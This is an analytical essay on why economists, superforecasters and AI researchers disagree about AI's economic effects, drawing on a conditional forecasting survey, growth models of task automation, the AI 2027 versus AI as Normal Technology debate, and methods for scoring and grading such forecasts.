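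Simple comparisons between groups of economists support the same conclusion. Those who gave rapid AI progress an above-median probability expected growth of 2.6% in the late 2020s, while the rest expected 2.2%. Assuming rapid progress, the first group expected slightly less growth than the rest, 3.3% against 3.5%. The economists on the Forecasting Research Institute's monthly panel thought rapid progress more likely than the main sample did, but forecast the same 2.5% growth.

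The largest gaps are between people who were told to assume the same AI capabilities. Economists who expected growth of at least 5% in the late 2020s under rapid progress also expected only 46.6% of adults to be in the labor force in 2050, while the other economists expected 58%. Among superforecasters, the figures were 30% and 59%, though only ten were in the high-growth group.

Economists who gave rapid AI progress similar odds disagreed about how fast firms would adopt AI, whether new jobs would replace lost ones, and how institutions and regulators would respond. The decomposition of disagreement covers only economic quantities, so we can't tell from it how much political scientists would disagree about Congress if they all assumed the same AI capabilities.

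Even if all economists agreed on the odds and the central forecasts, more than four-fifths of the variance in near-term growth would remain. Some of that variance comes from uncertainty about recessions and trade wars, which neither economists nor AI forecasters can do much to remove.

### When effects are small, the odds hardly matter

The low share attributed to disagreement about capabilities depends partly on how much economists think capabilities matter. Suppose two economists both expect 2% growth if progress is slow, but one gives rapid progress a 20% chance and the other gives it 60%. The table shows their overall forecasts when they agree about how much growth rapid progress would bring.

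| Growth both expect under rapid progress | Forecast with a 20% chance | Forecast with a 60% chance | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 2.2% | 2.6% | 0.4 points |
| 7% | 3.0% | 5.0% | 2.0 points |
| 18% | 5.2% | 11.6% | 6.4 points |

Their disagreement about AI is the same in each row, but it barely affects the forecast if rapid progress adds one point to growth and dominates it if rapid progress adds sixteen. Variance squares the gaps, so the second gap, which is five times the first, contributes 25 times as much variance.

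Karger and colleagues illustrate their method with an invented example that gives the opposite result from their survey. One forecaster gives rapid AI progress a 40% chance and expects 8% growth with it and 2% without it. The other gives it a 10% chance and expects 6% growth with it and 2.4% without it. In this example, disagreement about the odds of rapid progress makes up 11% of the variance, and disagreement about outcomes only 3%. The method can therefore attribute more of the variance to either kind of disagreement, and with the real economists' answers it attributed more to disagreement about effects.

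The survey's economists are close to the first row of the table. Their median growth forecast for the late 2020s is 3.3% under rapid progress and about 2.3% otherwise. Raising the chance of rapid progress from 7% (the lower quartile) to 20% (the upper quartile) raises the overall forecast by just over 0.1 percentage points.

An AI researcher who thinks rapid progress would bring 18% growth could accept the survey's calculation and still care most about whether rapid progress is coming. But that researcher would first have to argue about AI's effects with economists who expect 3.5% growth under the same conditions, and persuade them.

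### What the broad premises hide

Merging slow and moderate progress hides some disagreement about AI's capabilities. Two economists can give rapid progress the same odds while one thinks slow progress is more likely than moderate progress and the other thinks the reverse. The method then treats the resulting difference in their growth forecasts as disagreement about AI's effects.

The survey's other figures suggest that the merger weakens the finding without reversing it. The lower and upper quartiles for the chance of slow progress are 17% and 60%. The median growth forecast is 2.0% for slow progress and 2.6% for moderate, so shifting those 43 points of probability from moderate to slow progress lowers expected growth by about 0.26 points. Economists disagree nearly three times as much about growth when they assume the same rate of progress. The middle half of their forecasts runs from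 1.5% to 2.2% for slow progress and from 2.2% to 3.0% for moderate.

Some of the disagreement about outcomes reflects views on immigration or aging, which would differ even under slow progress. Disagreement about near-term growth contributes 16.1 percentage points of variance, of which 10.5 come from the merged slow and moderate scenario. For participation in 2050, that scenario accounts for about 32 of nearly 40 points. Economists do disagree more about growth when they assume rapid progress, with the middle half of their forecasts spanning a range about twice as wide, so AI must explain part of the disagreement. But "disagreement about AI's effects" is too narrow a label for that row.

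The figures for 2050 are a weaker test than those for 2030 because the premises don't specify what AI can do in the 2040s. If economists disagree about AI's capabilities in that decade, the method counts that as a disagreement about its effects.

A similar problem arises at the top of the scale, because none of the three premises describes superintelligence. Imagine two economists who give rapid progress the same odds. They agree that AI at the level the survey describes would bring 4% growth, and that superintelligence would bring 20%. The first thinks a tenth of the futures that count as rapid progress would include superintelligence, and the second thinks half of them would. Their forecasts under rapid progress are:

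- First economist: 0.9 × 4% + 0.1 × 20% = 5.6%
- Second economist: 0.5 × 4% + 0.5 × 20% = 12%

The experts agree completely about the effects of each kind of AI, but the survey would record a 6.4-point gap in their forecasts of the effects of rapid progress.

Karger and colleagues accept that people may have pictured different amounts of progress beyond the threshold for "rapid", which would weaken their case against Cunningham. They think the effect was small, but their evidence concerns the balance between cognitive work and robotics, and doesn't show how far beyond the description people thought AI would go. The problem is probably minor for the economists, few of whom forecast very high growth, but it could matter much more for the AI experts, whose growth forecasts were higher and more varied.

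The survey and Cunningham's table also cover different people. The table compares economists who assumed roughly today's AI with modelers who assumed machines that can do everything, and that difference in assumptions explains much of the gap between their forecasts. The survey compares economists who all received the same three descriptions of AI, none of which describes AI as capable as the modelers assumed. Both conclusions could be right about the people they cover.

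A new survey could test this by splitting the top premise in two, one for AI that matches the best human workers and one for AI that far exceeds them. It would ask both economists and the AI researchers who expect explosive growth how likely each premise is and how fast the economy would grow under it. If the two groups gave similar growth figures but different odds, Cunningham would be right that they disagree about AI's capabilities rather than its effects. If economists still forecast 4% growth where the researchers forecast 20%, better forecasts of AI progress would do little to settle the dispute.

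## Do economists reason from the premise or from past growth?

The median economist surveyed by Karger and colleagues expects the US economy to grow by 3.5% a year in the late 2040s if AI progresses rapidly. It grew by about 4.1% a year from 1951 to 1973. The population was growing faster then, so output per person may still rise faster in the forecast than it did in the postwar boom. But critics doubt that growth would stay within its historical range if machines could surpass people at most tasks. They suspect that many economists accepted the premise, then looked at past growth and added a point or so.

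Some evidence from the survey suggests that economists reasoned partly from past growth. The survey displayed historical data prominently on screen, and Karger and colleagues accept that participants may have relied on it too heavily. In the economists' written reasons, the factors that carried the most weight, such as past growth rates and slow adoption, reflected existing views about economies and institutions more than the particular AI scenario.

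The answers about occupations are stronger evidence. Each participant ranked ten of 43 occupation groups by expected change in employment between 2025 and 2030, once without a premise and once assuming rapid progress. The rankings barely changed, and the differences were too small to distinguish from chance. Someone reasoning from AI that outdoes every freelance programmer and paralegal would presumably have moved those jobs well down the list. But few economists ranked any one group, and the period ends at the start of 2030, almost a year before the date of the premise.

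Some economists' forecasts also departed far from history, which the medians don't show. Karger and colleagues pooled the economists' full ranges of forecasts for 2050 under rapid progress and found a 14% chance that fewer than 45% of adults would be in the labor force and a 10% chance of growth above 8.4% a year. The United States has not come close to either since the Second World War.

### A worker that a factory can make

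Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, was making a broader version of this charge before the survey began. In *Applying traditional economic thinking to AGI* (2025), Byrnes imagines a combination of chips, software and remote-controlled robots that can do whatever an ambitious adult can, including founding companies and learning new skills. Economists trust three rules, all with plenty of history behind them, that can't all hold in that world:

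- When the number of workers grows, people find new and useful things for them to do, so labor keeps its value in the long run.
- When demand for a manufactured product grows, factories make more of it and the price falls.
- The world economy doesn't double every year.

An artificial worker is both labor and a manufactured product. Suppose one costs $10,000 to build and run for a year and does work worth $50,000. The second rule implies that manufacturers will respond to the profit by making many more. The first implies that the new ones will also find useful work, so they will keep earning far more than they cost. The number of artificial workers and total output then multiply every year, which contradicts the third rule. An economist who expects normal growth therefore has to drop one of the other two rules and explain why useful work runs out or why factories can't keep up. Byrnes thinks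 many economists accept all three.

Byrnes assumes free markets, the rule of law and AI that doesn't seize power, and considers these assumptions highly dubious. Byrnes is working out what follows from a premise, not making a forecast. The argument also includes a limit, since Byrnes expects the expansion to last until solar cells and factories cover the Earth's surface. Economists who point to shortages of energy or minerals expect the same kind of limit much sooner.

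Byrnes (2025), in *Four ways Econ makes people dumber re: future AI*, argues that the words "labor" and "capital" mislead economists. They learn to think of labor as people and capital as the tools that make people more productive, so they see AI as a tool. In the LessWrong discussion of that post, an economics professor agreed that colleagues typically assume, without saying so, that AI will always be a tool in people's hands. Another commenter called the post uncharitable because most economists, like most academics, simply doubt that superintelligence will arrive in the next decade or so. That doubt would explain why economists gave rapid progress low odds, but not why they forecast modest growth when told to assume rapid progress.

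Peter McCluskey took the survey as a superforecaster and was shocked to disagree so much with the other participants. In Bayesian Investor's *FRI's Forecast of AI Impacts* (2026), McCluskey forecasts that the US economy will grow 32% a year from 2030 to 2050, with a low of 11% and a high of 85%. The median superforecaster expected 2.5%. After twenty years, the economy would be about 260 times larger at 32% a year and eight times larger at 11%.

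The comparison is not exact. McCluskey had kept no record of his survey answers, so he reported his answers to equivalent questions on the institute's monthly panel. The panel's question covered 2030 to 2050, while Karger and colleagues report growth for the late 2040s, when McCluskey would expect growth to be higher still. The 32% is also an unconditional forecast, and he gave rapid progress a 49% chance, the highest of any superforecaster.

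But the odds of rapid progress explain little of the gap. McCluskey expects AI and robots to replace most human labor during the 2030s whether progress up to 2030 is moderate or rapid, so a delay of a couple of years hardly changes the forecast for 2050. On this view, human-level AI makes the economy grow in the same way as very fast population growth. The limit on growth would then be something like how fast factories can build robots, and manufacturing can expand by well over 20% a year.

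McCluskey looked for explanations in the economists' written reasons. One economist expected that an adoption boom in the early 2040s would be followed by fairly ordinary growth in the late 2040s, once industries were saturated with AI. McCluskey finds this implausible because AI would by then have removed most of the labor shortage that keeps growth at its usual rate. Another economist entered 20% growth for a best case of "material utopia for all" and added that such numbers become somewhat meaningless. McCluskey thinks this economist saw the possibility but was unwilling to put a useful number on it.

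McCluskey also suspects that the AI company employees who answered, only 30 of about 2,200 invited, were those who expected the least from AI and so had time to take part. This selection could help explain the AI experts' modest forecasts.

McCluskey also reasons from past growth, but over a longer period. One of the models behind the 32% comes from the economist Robin Hanson, who divides history into periods of steady growth, each much faster than the one before. Korinek makes a related point in the lecture *The economics of transformative AI*. For most of history land was scarce and people were plentiful, and the Industrial Revolution reversed this. If machines can do any job, people will stop being the scarce input, and the growth rates of the last two centuries will come from an economy that no longer exists.

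Many economists used to reject such possibilities outright. *What will remain for people to do* cites a group of eminent researchers who wrote in 2017 that history books are usually a safer guide to the future than science fiction. That attitude has since weakened, and economists now have a growing formal literature on machines that can do everything.

### Why growth might stay ordinary

An economist can take the premise seriously and still expect modest growth. One reason is that spending shifts to whatever remains expensive. In 1900 about 40% of American workers were in farming, and today fewer than 2% are. Machines made food cheap, and people spent the savings on things like health care and schooling, which are harder to mechanize, rather than on much more food. Further improvements in farming therefore add little to national growth now. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. If AI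 makes legal documents and software almost free, they too may become a tiny part of the economy, with growth depending on nurses and builders.

The survey's economists seem to have had something like this in mind, since they expected care and service work to expand greatly under rapid progress. But that premise also includes robots that can help in any home or factory. An economist who expects nursing to stay costly has to assume that robots still can't do much of it or that patients insist on a human nurse.

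Cunningham (2026), in the draft essay *Taking AGI Literally*, doubts that preferences for human work matter much for growth. Cunningham points out that people have spent two hundred years replacing local tailors and live musicians with factory clothes and recordings. Even if people kept paying extra for human teachers and therapists, that would protect those workers' incomes without slowing the production of anything else.

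Slow adoption is the reason economists gave most often, and it explains their forecasts for the late 2020s better than those for the late 2040s. Under rapid progress, they expected generative AI to assist with 24% of work hours in 2030 and 62% in 2050. Most of the delay would be over by then, although an hour in which a worker consults AI is very different from an hour of work that AI does alone.

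Cunningham uses a calculation to dispute the adoption argument. Cunningham supposes that AI can do every task a person can, including physical tasks through robots. The calculation starts with 100 million artificial workers, roughly the number of top-end chips likely to exist in 2030, and doubles them every year. In the standard formula, where labor earns two-thirds of income, doubling the workforce raises output by about 59%. The draft essay puts the increase at a third, which is too low. Capital would grow as well, so potential output would soon roughly double each year.

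Now suppose actual output closes only 3.5% of the gap to potential output each year, so it takes twenty years for half of any gain to arrive. If potential output doubles every year, it reaches 32 times its starting level after five years, and closing 3.5% of the gap that year adds more than the entire original economy. A steady delay therefore can't hold growth down for long if potential output keeps doubling.

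Regulation faces the same problem in this example. To keep growth at 3% a year, governments would have to hold output below 4% of its potential by the fifth year, and the rewards for evading the rules would be enormous. Governments have done something similar with nuclear power, which in many countries has for decades stayed far below what engineers could build, but a single energy source is much easier to restrict than all work.

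Scarce inputs are a better answer because nobody can quickly legislate or work around them. An economy that doubled every year would be about a thousand times larger after ten years, and it would need much more electricity, copper and land unless it learned to do without them. Cunningham accepts that growth must eventually run into such limits. The survey's economists expected AI to use 15% of US electricity in 2050 under rapid progress, up from about 1% in 2024. That is a large increase, but it doesn't suggest that power supply would be limiting the economy.

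Some people told Cunningham that their growth forecasts were moderate because advanced AI could either raise or lower GDP. Cunningham replies that, in that case, their low forecasts should be lower when they assume rapid AI progress than when they assume no particular AI scenario. For the late 2020s, the economists' median low forecast was slightly higher under rapid progress, at 1.2% compared with 1.0%.

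### Most tasks or all tasks

In Cunningham's account, potential output doubles without limit because AI can do everything. If people still have to do some of the work, output may have a ceiling, and a simple model shows how high it would be.

Imagine an economy made up of many tasks that matter equally. AI does a share *s* of them for free and in unlimited quantities, and workers move freely into the rest. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily people can use more of one task in place of another. When σ is below 1, they can't easily do so, just as a hospital can't make up for a shortage of nurses with better paperwork. Output per person can then rise at most by a factor of:

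(1 − *s*)^(−1/(1 − σ))

Suppose σ = 0.5 and AI does half of all tasks, in whatever quantity is useful. At this value of σ, that doubles output even if nobody changes jobs. The people who used to do those tasks then move to the other half, so twice as many workers do each remaining task and output doubles again. Output is now four times its original level, and adding more AI can't raise it further. The table shows the maximum rise in output for other shares of tasks, with σ still at 0.5, and the average growth per year if the whole gain takes twenty years.

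| Share of tasks automated | Maximum rise in output per person | Growth per year over 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.8 times | 2.9% |
| 50% | 4 times | 7.2% |
| 90% | 100 times | 26% |
| 99% | 10,000 times | 58% |
| 100% | No limit from labor | No limit from labor |

"Most tasks" could mean anything from 51% to 99% of tasks, which in this model implies anything from a fourfold gain to a ten-thousandfold one. "All tasks" is a different premise, because no human work remains to limit the gain. Clancy and Besiroglu began their debate about explosive growth by supposing AI that could do "most or all tasks", which combines the two. Karger and colleagues summarize their rapid scenario as AI that surpasses people at *most* cognitive and physical tasks. Cunningham calls that scenario "pretty close" to AI that can do *every* task, and is puzzled by the economists' answers to it. In the model,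 the difference between "most" and "every" can matter more than anything else.

The model also allows a rough estimate of how many tasks AI would have to automate for the economists' forecast to hold. In that forecast, rapid progress adds about 1.5 percentage points to annual growth compared with slow progress, which would make the economy about a third larger after twenty years. With σ at 0.5, automating roughly 15% of tasks would produce that gain. If only half the potential gain had arrived by 2050, the share would have to be roughly 25%. Those shares look low for AI as capable as the rapid premise describes.

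An economist could defend a low forecast by choosing a smaller σ. If people can't substitute between tasks at all, automating half of them can only double output, and automating 90% raises it tenfold. Machines are also neither free nor unlimited, and displaced lawyers can't easily become nurses. If an economist stated the share of tasks automated, the value of σ and the speed of adoption behind a 3.5% forecast, readers could see that it came from the premise. They can't tell this from the median alone.

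The ceiling can also rise. It doubles if AI makes scientific discoveries that let each nurse care for twice as many patients. Cunningham cites work by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones that distinguishes automating ordinary tasks from automating research. Gradually automating ordinary tasks can fit with normal growth if the tasks depend strongly on one another, while gradually automating research could make growth explode. New kinds of work that only people can do would lower the ceiling by reducing the share of work that AI covers.

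Korinek and Suh's model, in which AI takes over every task, has no such ceiling. As an invented example of how growth there can reach 18% a year, suppose $100 worth of machines produces $60 of output a year, the owners spend $24 of it on new machines, and $6 worth of the old ones wear out. The next year there is $118 worth of machines, and output is 18% higher. Human labor doesn't enter the calculation, so growth can continue for as long as energy and materials last. When AI can do only half the tasks, extra machines soon stop helping because output is limited by how fast people can do the other half.

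An economy growing 18% a year becomes about 27 times larger in twenty years, well short of the 100-fold ceiling for 90% automation. That ceiling assumes unlimited free machines, whereas firms in Korinek and Suh's model have to pay for theirs. So full automation need not bring faster growth in its first two decades than very extensive automation could, but its growth isn't eventually limited by the supply of human labor.

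Restrepo (2025), an economist at Yale, shows that machines don't have to do literally all tasks for growth to be unhindered. Restrepo separates bottleneck work, which is essential for such growth, from supplementary work, which isn't. Live theater might be supplementary, since an economy can grow very fast without more actors. Once machines do all the bottleneck work, output grows with the supply of computing power, even if people keep some supplementary jobs. Wages settle at the cost of the computing power needed to do the same work, and labor's share of GDP falls towards zero. The simple model treats every task as a bottleneck, so it overstates how much the last few percent of tasks matter if they are mostly jobs like acting.

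Some proponents of explosive growth consider it uncertain even given the premise. Karger and colleagues cite a 2024 review in which Ege Erdil and Besiroglu gave it roughly even odds by 2100 if AI can broadly substitute for human labor, because regulation, physical limits or a failure to align AI could prevent it. An economist who thinks explosive growth is unlikely may therefore judge those obstacles more likely to prevent it. But if the economist accepts that AI can do every essential task, the obstacles alone have to justify the low probability.

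### AI as a normal technology

Some computer scientists also expect AI to spread slowly. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton published *AI as Normal Technology* in April 2025, the same month as *AI 2027*. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed economies gradually because firms and institutions needed time to adapt. They think AI could eventually automate most cognitive tasks, as machines have automated most physical ones, while people control the systems and decide how to use them. They expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years.

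In July 2025 some authors from both sides spent two days at a workshop looking for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. They then wrote a joint essay, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Asterisk, 2025), with the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini preparing the first draft. They agree that AI will be at least as big a deal as the internet, that good test scores won't guarantee it can handle everyday tasks reliably, and that people will probably still do most jobs in early 2029. Both teams want AI companies to be more transparent and governments to watch for any secret, rapid jump in capabilities.

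Most of their agreement depends on whether strong AGI has arrived. The essay defines strong AGI as AI that can do virtually everything top humans can do, but faster and cheaper. Before it arrives, both teams expect AI to behave like a normal technology. They expect that people whose tasks AI takes over will usually be able to switch to other tasks, and that the whole process will speed up only until something else holds it back. If companies develop and deploy strong AGI within a decade, both teams agree that the result would not be normal at all.

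This is close to the difference between automating most tasks and automating all of them, which neither team took from an economic model. The *AI 2027* team adds that AI might stop being normal somewhat earlier, especially if moving from most jobs to nearly all jobs takes a long time. The ceiling at 90% in the table above is already very high, which is a reason to agree.

So Narayanan and Kapoor accept the premise that critics want economists to accept, but doubt that it will come true soon. The *AI 2027* team thought strong AGI more likely than not within ten years. This part of the dispute is mainly about AI's capabilities, as Cunningham argued in 2025. According to AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the biggest disagreement is whether AI will start to improve itself in the next two to ten years and so overcome the obstacles that Narayanan and Kapoor describe.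 Narayanan and Kapoor reply that better technical design can't remove bottlenecks in the outside world, though they admit they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself.

They also question whether anyone can separate what AI can do from how widely people use it. They think building strong AGI will require learning from real-world use, so slow adoption will slow the technology itself. McCluskey also rejects the separation, but argues that AI capable enough to start and run companies wouldn't have to wait for existing firms to adopt it, so better AI would speed up its own spread. Karger and colleagues told participants to treat capability and adoption as distinct, which McCluskey thinks may be reasonable for the next few years but not for 2050.

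The joint essay also suggests a more sympathetic explanation for the economists' answers. Narayanan and Kapoor say that if strong AGI arrives within a decade, their framework will have failed or stopped being useful, and they don't offer another for that world. An economist who shares their view but has to assume something close to strong AGI by 2030 may accept the premise sincerely, have no method for it, and so fall back on the history of electricity. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), also by Narayanan and Kapoor, makes a similar point, that it is hard to understand one worldview when you're committed to another.

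### Premises and normal politics

The same question applies to forecasts of politics. A political expert who accepts a premise about AI may still assume that parties, elections and Congress will work much as they do now. Cunningham thinks this conflicts with the fairly orthodox view that political structures largely follow from economic ones. If AI transformed the economy, politics would probably change too.

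Attendees at Threshold 2030, a 2024 workshop in Boston, did adjust their accounts of politics to the premise. They described more efficient bureaucracies under the weakest premise and AI systems drafting most of the political agenda under the strongest. Yet even under the strongest, they expected voters to demand more redistribution and regulation, as voters might in any deep recession. Most attendees were economists, AI policy experts or forecasters, so their accounts are weak evidence of how political scientists would reason.

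Whether normal politics is a good guide depends partly on which economic premise comes true. If labor's share of output fell only to 45%, as economists expect by 2050 under rapid progress, governments would collect less from wages, but they could raise other taxes, and strikes would still give workers some leverage. In Restrepo's model, labor's share falls almost to zero. If that happened, governments would depend on taxing the owners of computing power, and strikes would disrupt very little production.

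Voters could still have influence. Retired Americans pay little tax on wages and can't strike, but politicians of both parties are very reluctant to cut Social Security. Votes alone can protect people's incomes, at least while elections are fair and there is something to tax. This matters in Korinek's model, where workers' wages collapse unless the government redistributes the gains.

The survey's policy questions give mixed evidence on whether economists adjusted their forecasts to the premise. They expected retraining grants to raise labor force participation in 2030 by half a percentage point when given no premise, and by a full point under rapid progress. They expected a basic income to lower participation by two points in both cases, although AI that outperforms every clerk would presumably change how many people choose to give up work. Several wrote that policies designed for a normal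 economy could be inadequate if AI improves faster than people can retrain.

These questions were about a policy's effects once it became law, not whether Congress would act. Neither Karger and colleagues nor the workshop's organizers asked political scientists how likely governments were to act under each of several premises.

Such a test could consist of two questions. Political scientists would estimate the chance that Congress creates a permanent income for displaced workers by 2032, first supposing that AI can do half of all jobs and then that it can do every job, with unemployment at 8% in both cases. An expert who looks only at how Congress has behaved when unemployment was high would give the same answer to both. That might be sensible for the first question, because many displaced workers could expect to find other work and Congress could extend unemployment insurance until they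 did. It would be a mistake for the second, because Congress designed unemployment insurance for people between jobs, and most people who lost a job in that world would have no reason to expect another.

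## How the forecasts are scored, and who has been closer so far

An economist who reasons carefully from a premise and one who adds a percentage point to past growth can both forecast 3.5% growth. Scoring their forecasts over enough questions shows whose are closer to the outcomes, but not how either economist reached them.

For yes-or-no questions, forecasters mostly use the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability they gave and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a political scientist gives a 70% chance that Congress will create a benefit for displaced workers. The score is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if Congress does and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The IARPA tournament used an older version that adds the squared errors for "yes" and "no", which doubles every score.

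Under this rule, forecasters do best by giving the probability they believe. If the political scientist believes 70%, the expected score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Answering 90% to sound decisive would worsen it to 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, the same as always answering 50%.

Quantities such as growth need a different rule. Under rapid AI progress, the typical economist in Karger and colleagues' survey gave 5.5% as the high figure for growth in the late 2020s, the level growth has only a 10% chance of exceeding. A common rule adds a penalty of 0.9 for each percentage point by which the outcome exceeds the high figure, and 0.1 for each point by which it falls short. The penalty would be 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.35 if growth were 7%, and 0.1 × 2.5 = 0.25 if it were 3%. An economist who names a huge number to be safe is therefore penalized nearly every time.

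### Most conditional forecasts never get a score

A conditional forecast can be scored only if its premise comes true. Karger and colleagues collected three sets of forecasts, each based on a different description of AI progress by 2030. A panel will judge which description fits best, and only the forecasts for that one can be scored. The economists' own estimates imply a 14% chance that the forecasts for rapid progress will ever be scored.

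Each question has only one answer. If AI progress is rapid and growth averages 4%, the scorer compares all 69 economists' forecasts with that one number. A banking crisis in 2028 could give the most pessimistic economists the best scores for reasons unrelated to AI.

Forecasters also have little to gain from thinking hard about a premise they consider unlikely. Karger and colleagues offered the experts ten $500 prizes for the best written reasons rather than for accuracy, which nobody could have judged for years.

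Organizers could instead ask many short-term conditional questions, so that plenty of the conditions come true within months. But skill at ordinary questions may not carry over to conditional ones. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI forecasting systems now equal or beat the best people on ordinary questions. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions about a year earlier, the systems then available did significantly worse. The institute's researchers expect gradual improvement and are preparing a new test.

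People's odds on the three premises are easier to score, because exactly one premise must turn out to be true. The Brier score adds up the squared errors for all three, so it runs from 0 to 2, and giving each premise a third scores 0.67. The table shows what three sets of odds would score if each premise came true. The third set comes from the superforecaster Peter McCluskey, in Bayesian Investor.

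| Odds from | If slow fits best | If moderate fits best | If rapid fits best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists (39%, 47%, 14%) | 0.62 | 0.45 | 1.11 |
| Superforecasters (45%, 42%, 13%) | 0.50 | 0.55 | 1.15 |
| McCluskey (3%, 48%, 49%) | 1.41 | 0.51 | 0.49 |

The economists' and McCluskey's scores will differ greatly if AI progress turns out slow or rapid, but will be almost the same if it turns out moderate. This is true even though one side thought rapid progress more than three times as likely as the other did. Moderate progress, which the economists considered most likely, would therefore do the least to settle their disagreement.

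Some checks are possible before 2030. Karger and colleagues tested forecasts for consistency, and anyone can watch leading indicators, such as AI companies' revenue or the share of work done with AI, to see which of the three descriptions the world is approaching.

### Which premise late 2026 resembles

The economists gave a 39% chance that the slow description would still fit best at the end of 2030. AI has already exceeded parts of that description with four years to go.

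Under the slow premise, AI can do half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person a day. The longest time horizon METR has measured is now 27 hours, more than three working days, so AI is well beyond the premise on tasks with checkable answers. OpenAI's agents still fail at most of the company's own day-long research tasks, although those are probably harder than a typical freelance job.

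The premise also requires AI to be as reliable as a professional. A system that always succeeds at half of the jobs and always fails at the rest meets this requirement for the first half, while a system with an even chance on every job meets it for none. A time horizon alone doesn't distinguish these two systems.

Under the moderate premise, AI handles almost all freelance software jobs that take up to five days, or about 40 hours. The writer Benjamin Todd thinks METR's 80% time horizon is on track for about 6 hours at the end of 2026. If it then doubled every 3.6 months, it would reach 40 hours about ten months later. That would be three years ahead of the premise, if an 80% success rate counts as "almost all". Horizons for real work may be far shorter. Naam estimates that agents reach an 80% success rate only on tasks that take a person about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

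Research has moved fastest in mathematics. In the slow premise, an AI assistant writes literature reviews as well as a capable PhD student. The blogger Zvi reports in *AI #196* that in November 2026 Claude and Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, which had been one of the most famous open problems. In the rapid premise, AI researchers do years of work in months or days, and parts of mathematics already look like that. The moderate premise, in which automated labs quickly improve solar cells, is harder to reach because experiments take time.

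Progress has been uneven elsewhere. In the slow premise, AI writes respectable short stories, but Zvi still considers AI "remarkably bad" at writing. Robots in that premise can slowly unload the dishwasher in some homes, and in the moderate one robotaxis can drive anywhere a person can. Business Standard's *AI is transforming tech, but its wider revolution is still delayed* notes that self-driving cars are nowhere near ubiquitous. That partly reflects adoption, which the premises deliberately leave out, but robots are the most likely reason a panel would choose a weaker description.

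If AI in 2030 matched the rapid description in coding and mathematics and the slow one in housework, a panel might settle on "moderate" as a compromise. The scorer would then compare the economists' forecasts for the moderate scenario with a world that the moderate description doesn't fit.

### Grading AI 2027 by its pace

*AI 2027* is a scenario without probabilities to score, so Lifland and Kokotajlo graded it by comparing the actual pace of events with the pace it predicted. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) converts each numerical prediction into a ratio, where 1 means progress is on schedule and 0.5 means it is moving at half the predicted speed.

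OpenAI's valuation gives a rough example of the scoring. Investors valued the company at $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025. In the scenario, the leading company is worth $500 billion by June, but OpenAI reached that value in October. The increase took about six months instead of two, so it happened at about a third of the scenario's pace.

In February 2026 the team estimated that overall progress was at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. Averaging across categories gave 58–66%, while weighting every prediction equally gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The equally weighted figures were higher because 7 of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, which was mostly on schedule. The team preferred the category averages because it considers computing power a less direct sign of what AI can do.

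When Lifland and colleagues repeated the exercise in August 2026, the range was 70–90%, and Kokotajlo summarized it as 75%. The table compares some of the scenario's predictions with what happened.

| Prediction | In *AI 2027* | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Leading company's annualized revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's annualized revenue, September 2026 | $38 billion | About $65 billion |
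| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading American company's lead over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |
| China's lag behind the best American models | About 6 months | About 4 months |
| China merges its AI projects into a national effort | Mid-2026 | No sign of it by August 2026 |

The lowest score in February, 17%, was for how much AI speeds up the work of AI researchers. By then, a METR trial had found that AI tools slowed experienced programmers down in early 2025, and the team had lowered its estimate of where the speedup started. Its estimate for the end of 2025 was about the same as its original estimate for the beginning of the year. One of the graders explained on the blog Second Thoughts that this revision accounts for most of the low score. If the team had kept its original,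 mistaken starting point, the score would have been much higher.

By August, the scenario's biggest error was in public attention to AI. In the scenario, a growing share of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem, but the survey the team uses shows no increase. Lifland and colleagues wondered whether they should have picked a different measure, since AI seems to them much more prominent than it was a year earlier. A reader objected that a survey should correct exactly this kind of impression among people who work on AI. The team also noted a suggestion to leave public attention out of the calculation, because it doesn't speed up AI progress.

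Forecasters who grade themselves have to make many decisions like this one, and each can change the result. The August grading left out the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, which had included one of the scenario's clearest misses, so some of the rise from 65% to 75% may come from the change in what was counted. In February the team also compared progress on METR's tasks with two versions of its own forecast, because its original graph contained an error. Actual progress was 0.66 times as fast as the published curve predicted and 1.04 times as fast as the corrected one predicted.

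The team reported both figures and published its predictions and results in a spreadsheet. Outsiders are sometimes more lenient than the team. *Checking in on AI-2027* calls the coding prediction remarkably close, because a model scored 82% on September 29, 2025, one month late. The team graded the same prediction by the best score as of mid-year and judged the result disappointing.

In November 2026, METR estimated that AI progress at Anthropic was about twice its historical rate (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times) and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that this puts AI's contribution to its own progress five months ahead of the scenario. Their most aggressive forecast in August had given this result less than a 4% chance by November. They now think an AI that could replace a company's whole research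 staff will probably arrive in 2027.

Others think this goes too far. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi puts the chance of such a system in 2027 at a little under 50%. Naam cites work by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. Naam also estimates that the original *AI 2027* scenario overstates the length of the real tasks AI can do by a factor of more than 100. So *AI 2027* is five months too slow by one measure, which depends on METR's guess about what caused the speedup at one company, and far too fast by another, which depends on task records from two other companies.

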